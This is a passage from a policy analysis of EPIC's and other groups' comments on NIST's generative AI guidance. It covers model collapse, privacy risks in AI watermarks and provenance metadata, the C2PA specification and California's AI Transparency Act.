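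The second point concerns model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model reproduces that frequency exactly. A developer then trains a second model only on 1,000 documents written by the first. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37, or 37%

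If the fact is missing, the second model can't learn it, and neither can any later model trained only on the second model's output. Rare facts are lost this way much sooner than common ones.

EPIC quoted Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who wrote in a 2023 paper that this process is inevitable. That prediction is too strong for real AI development. Two months before the filing, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that models avoided collapse when each generation added synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it. In the example, the fact would still be in the original documents. Developers can also filter synthetic data for quality, and leading models have become far more capable since 2024 even as AI content has spread across the internet. EPIC's narrower worry, that newcomers without older archives will find it harder to collect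 good training data, is more plausible.

NIST did not add data degradation as a thirteenth risk, but it discusses model collapse in the final Profile under harmful bias and homogenization, writing that collapse can occur when training relies too much on synthetic data. This claim is more cautious than EPIC's and fits the later evidence better. The Profile covers misinformation and the loss of public trust under information integrity, but not the simpler problem of useful pages getting lost among bad ones.

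Most of EPIC's other proposals for the list of risks had little visible effect. NIST kept confabulation (confidently stated but false model output) separate from information integrity. It did not add election manipulation to the entry on dangerous content, or the effects of data centers on nearby communities to the entry on the environment. It does mention labor markets and the creative economies as examples of wider effects, but not in the entries on human-AI interaction and intellectual property, where EPIC wanted them.

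## Privacy in watermarks and metadata

Information that helps viewers check a picture can also expose the person who made it. EPIC did not raise this problem in its comments on AI 100-4, but several other groups did, and NIST wrote more about it in the final report.

### What provenance data can reveal

Metadata may show when and where someone took or generated a picture, what device or software they used, and who they are. People who don't know that their tools record this can reveal it. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, pointed out in its comments on the draft that the same could happen with job and immigration applications, medical scans and financial forms. It also warned that metadata can identify groups as well as individuals.

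A digital signature may also identify someone. In the final report, NIST explains that either the tool or the author can sign a picture's metadata. An author who signs needs a certificate from an organization that has verified their identity. A tool's signature may reveal only which product made the picture, if the manufacturer doesn't give each device or user a separate key.

Suppose a woman uses an AI image generator to make a satirical picture of her country's president and posts it under a pseudonym. The platform strips the metadata, which protects her, but a covert watermark remains. The table compares a watermark that identifies the image only as AI-generated with one that contains her account number.

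| Stage | "Made by AI" only | With her account number |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The generator hides the same signal in every user's pictures | The generator hides her number in the picture, perhaps without telling her |
| Upload | The signal survives but doesn't distinguish her from other users | Her number survives in a post she thinks is anonymous |
| Detection | Officials with a detector learn that the picture is synthetic | Officials with a detector can also link it to other pictures she has made |
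| Disclosure of company records | The watermark doesn't point to any account | The number leads officials to her account, and probably to her name |

An account number takes up very little room. With 33 bits, a company could give everyone on Earth a different number:

2^33 ≈ 8.6 billion

NIST notes that a watermark has limited capacity, and that repeating the same data makes the mark harder to destroy. If a picture has room for 990 hidden bits, a 33-bit number fits 30 times, while a single bit fits 990 times. All else being equal, a watermark that reveals less about the user is therefore more durable. EPIC wanted both durable watermarks and data minimization, and could have used this point to argue for them together.

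Even the simpler watermark doesn't guarantee anonymity, because the company may keep logs. Suppose its users make 10 million pictures a day, and officials know from another source the second at which the generator made this one:

10,000,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 116 pictures per second

Someone with access to the logs would only have to look through about 116 pictures to find hers. A company that stores everything its model produces could also search for a match directly. NIST mentions this method as a possible form of provenance tracking but leaves its privacy implications to future research.

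Viewers can also lose privacy. Some metadata contains a web address for further details, and whoever runs that site can track attempts to open it. A journalist who checks a leaked picture this way might alert the government that she is investigating. She could instead compute the picture's hash on her own computer and look it up in a database, without sending the picture anywhere. The database operator could still see which hash she looked up.

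### EPIC's data minimization request

EPIC made its main privacy request in Part I of the filing, which covers the draft Generative AI Profile. It asked NIST to include data minimization and purpose limitation in its recommended actions, as limits on the data that companies gather to train, test and "operate" generative AI systems. Purpose limitation means that a company may use data only for the purpose for which it was collected.

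EPIC argued that developers have an incentive to gather more and more data, regardless of its quality or relevance. It said that bad data makes inaccurate output more likely, and that a model may disclose accurate but sensitive information, either in an unrelated conversation or after an attack. The argument about disclosure is stronger, because a model can't repeat a home address it was never given, while a smaller dataset is more accurate only if the developer removes the bad data.

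EPIC also quoted an earlier NIST publication, which said that models perform better as the size and quality of their training data increase. Developers therefore collect a lot of data and have a reason to resist EPIC's request. Purpose limitations are particularly hard to apply to training a general-purpose model, because almost any text or picture might help with some task. They are easier to apply to the data a company collects while running its service. If someone uploads a family photo to have the background removed, the company can do that without keeping the photo for training.

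The word "operate" might also cover the records that link a watermark to a user's account. Under a strict rule, a company that only needs to tell viewers that a picture is synthetic would have no reason to put an account number in it. EPIC did not make this argument, and Part II set no privacy conditions for watermarks or metadata.

EPIC's February 2024 comments do not seem to fill the gap. EPIC's summary of them includes only a general call for data minimization and no privacy conditions for watermarks. The sentence on watermarking that EPIC quoted from them in June concerns marks "for end-users". Telling end users that AI made a picture doesn't require personal data, so EPIC's position was consistent. Even so, a company could have followed EPIC's advice on durability by giving every user a permanent hidden number, which one more sentence in Part II could have ruled out.

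EPIC clearly thought data minimization mattered beyond model training. In its notice about the filing, EPIC listed it first among techniques that would work across different AI systems, ahead of impact assessments and red-teaming.

### What other groups asked for

Public Knowledge, a group that works on technology and copyright policy, gave the warning that EPIC left out. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia (2024) argued that making provenance tracking more robust, for example by hiding it from users or making the data hard to remove, can worsen the risk to privacy. He asked NIST to acknowledge these risks in AI 100-4 and the Generative AI Profile, and to encourage companies to minimize them. He also wanted companies to consider whether tracking was useful enough to justify the risks.

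The World Privacy Forum made the most detailed requests. It saw a conflict between preserving metadata for provenance tracking and reducing the amount of sensitive data in circulation. It doubted that asking users to opt in or out would resolve this, because the data may pass through many companies and countries afterward. The group suggested automated limits on how later recipients use the data and thought legal rules might also be necessary.

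EPIC also asked NIST to draw on existing digital identity guidance, study the risks to human rights, and cover biometric data such as face prints. On biometrics, it pointed to rules that the White House budget office issued for federal agencies in March 2024.

The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a nonprofit that works on data practices, said that provenance data can reveal personal information to people with whom the user never meant to share it. It added that provenance data can also protect privacy, for instance by helping a company show that it has respected people's preferences about their data. It asked NIST to explore privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use or check data while revealing less of it. NIST's draft had already proposed similar research into cryptography that reveals as little as possible to watermark detectors.

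The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) discusses privacy mostly in general terms. The organization wanted companies, researchers and users to work out how to label content at scale, through a process with privacy and free expression at its center. It had already published privacy principles for digital watermarking in 2008, which the Future of Privacy Forum cited.

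### How NIST revised its report

NIST discussed the privacy of metadata in two paragraphs of the draft. It warned that people might unknowingly reveal when, where and with what device they had made a picture, and that vulnerable people could be at particular risk. It said users should generally be able to opt in and to choose what to remove. It said far less about the privacy of watermarks. A table entry on marks hidden in a diffusion model's starting noise listed "privacy concerns" as a limitation without explaining them.

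NIST gave watermark privacy its own subsection in the final report. It explains that a watermark that can carry extra data could leak sensitive information, especially if a tool embeds facts about its users without their knowledge. Covert watermarks are a particular concern because they are built to persist and are hard for people to detect. Garcia had made much the same argument.

NIST also expanded its discussion of metadata. NIST now says that leaks could, in extreme cases, enable human rights abuses. It also describes how someone could track people who look up remote metadata, and admits that nobody can enforce a recommendation to let users opt in. A careless or malicious company could claim to promote transparency while exposing its users.

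NIST very probably took the wording of one sentence in its final report from the World Privacy Forum's comments. The group had written that sharing metadata across separate systems creates "multiple windows for legitimate or illegitimate access, sharing and exposure", and NIST wrote that it creates "many windows for legitimate and illegitimate access, sharing, and exposure". The report's next sentence, on letting people control or delete their metadata, resembles a point from the Future of Privacy Forum, though that wording is more common. Similar ideas alone, as with EPIC's points on durability, are weak evidence that a particular comment had an effect.

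In its discussion of metadata, NIST recommends a document by the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of internet protocols, as a starting point for privacy guidelines. The board's suggested measures include data minimization, user participation and security. EPIC made a related request, but it concerned the data behind AI systems and addressed a different NIST document.

NIST still did not fully meet several of EPIC's requests. It did not tell companies to keep personal identifiers out of covert watermarks, or to consider whether tracking is worth the risk. Neither of its privacy subsections mentions biometric data. The subsections describe the dangers well but leave developers to decide what to do about them.

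### Keeping provenance data without exposing people

NIST describes stripping metadata as a tradeoff between protecting users' privacy and letting viewers check where a picture came from. A compromise that removes only the personal details would still invalidate an ordinary digital signature, because the signature covers all the metadata together and fails if even one detail is deleted.

The specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) offers a way to avoid this problem. A C2PA record consists of separate statements, for example about the editing history or the location. The signature covers a list of hashes, one for each statement, so an editing tool can later delete the location without breaking the signature. The tool must record that it deleted something. Deleting the location protects people only in copies made afterward, since earlier copies still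 contain it.

The C2PA specification also recommends that tools create metadata only for users who have opted in. Since version 2.0, released in 2024, the core specification has focused on the hardware or software that made a file, and creators who want to name themselves can add a separate identity statement. That default is sensible for the satirist, who needs viewers to know nothing about her, but governments might not leave the choice to her. The World Privacy Forum cited an analysis by the human rights organization WITNESS, which found that states could use the C2PA system to enforce laws requiring journalists to identify themselves.

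California has gone further than NIST by writing privacy limits into a law that requires providers to mark AI-generated content. The AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026. Where technically feasible, a provider must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio its system generates. The disclosure must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, and it must be very hard to remove.

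The Act separates "system provenance data", such as the type of tool, from "personal provenance data", which someone could reasonably connect to a particular user. Providers must offer a free detection tool that shows the system data but not the personal data. They generally can't collect personal information about its users, which addresses the risk to the journalist checking a picture. They also can't keep personal provenance data from submitted files.

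These rules would stop officials from using the public tool to read the satirist's account number, but they protect her less well from the company. The company might be able to find her in its logs using the required identifier and time of creation, and the limits on the detection tool don't require it to delete those logs.

From January 2027, the amended Act will also bar large platforms from knowingly stripping system provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, where keeping it is technically feasible. The ban doesn't cover personal provenance data, so a platform could delete a person's name from a picture's metadata and keep the statement that AI made the picture. Doing the same with a covert watermark would be much harder, because the platform may not be able to read or edit it.
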